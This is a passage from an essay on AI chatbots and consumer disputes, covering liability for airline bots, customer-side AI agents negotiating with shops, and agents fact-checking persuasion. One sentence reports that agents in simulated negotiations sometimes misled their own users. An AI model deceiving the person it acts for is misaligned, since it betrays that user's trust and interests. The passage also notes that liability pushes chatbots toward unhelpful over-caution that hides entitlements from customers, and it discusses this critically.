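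Liability can also make answers less useful. The safest chatbot for an airline would refer every question about bereavement fares to a long policy page, and some customers would never find the discount. A court could reduce this problem by treating a clear, correct answer with a link to the full terms as good evidence of care, while still making the firm pay when the answer was wrong.

### An AI on the user's side

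The customer with the kettle could also go to bed and leave their own AI agent to argue with the shop's chatbot. The agent wouldn't feel petty about arguing over £60 or get tired. It could quote the relevant law at midnight, so it would offset the shop's advantages in speed, knowledge and stamina. If the shop assigned a human to deal with the agent, the guidelines on Article 50 would require the agent to disclose that it was an AI acting for the customer.

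However, agents with equal stamina can still differ in skill. In Anthropic's market, people with the weaker model got worse prices and didn't notice. In simulated negotiations, agents sometimes misled their own users. A shop that handles thousands of disputes has the resources to test its chatbot against the common agents, while a customer may use whatever came with their phone. The customer also has to tell the agent how little they would accept, which would help the shop if it leaked.

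An agent could help with persuasion too. It could check all 37 claims about the city centre and list important facts that the persuader left out. Unlike a limit on length, this takes no information away. But a user who can't check 37 claims can't easily check the agent's findings either, and an agent built on the same model as the persuader may repeat its mistakes. Comparing agents from two developers would help, because the user could concentrate on the few claims where the agents disagree.
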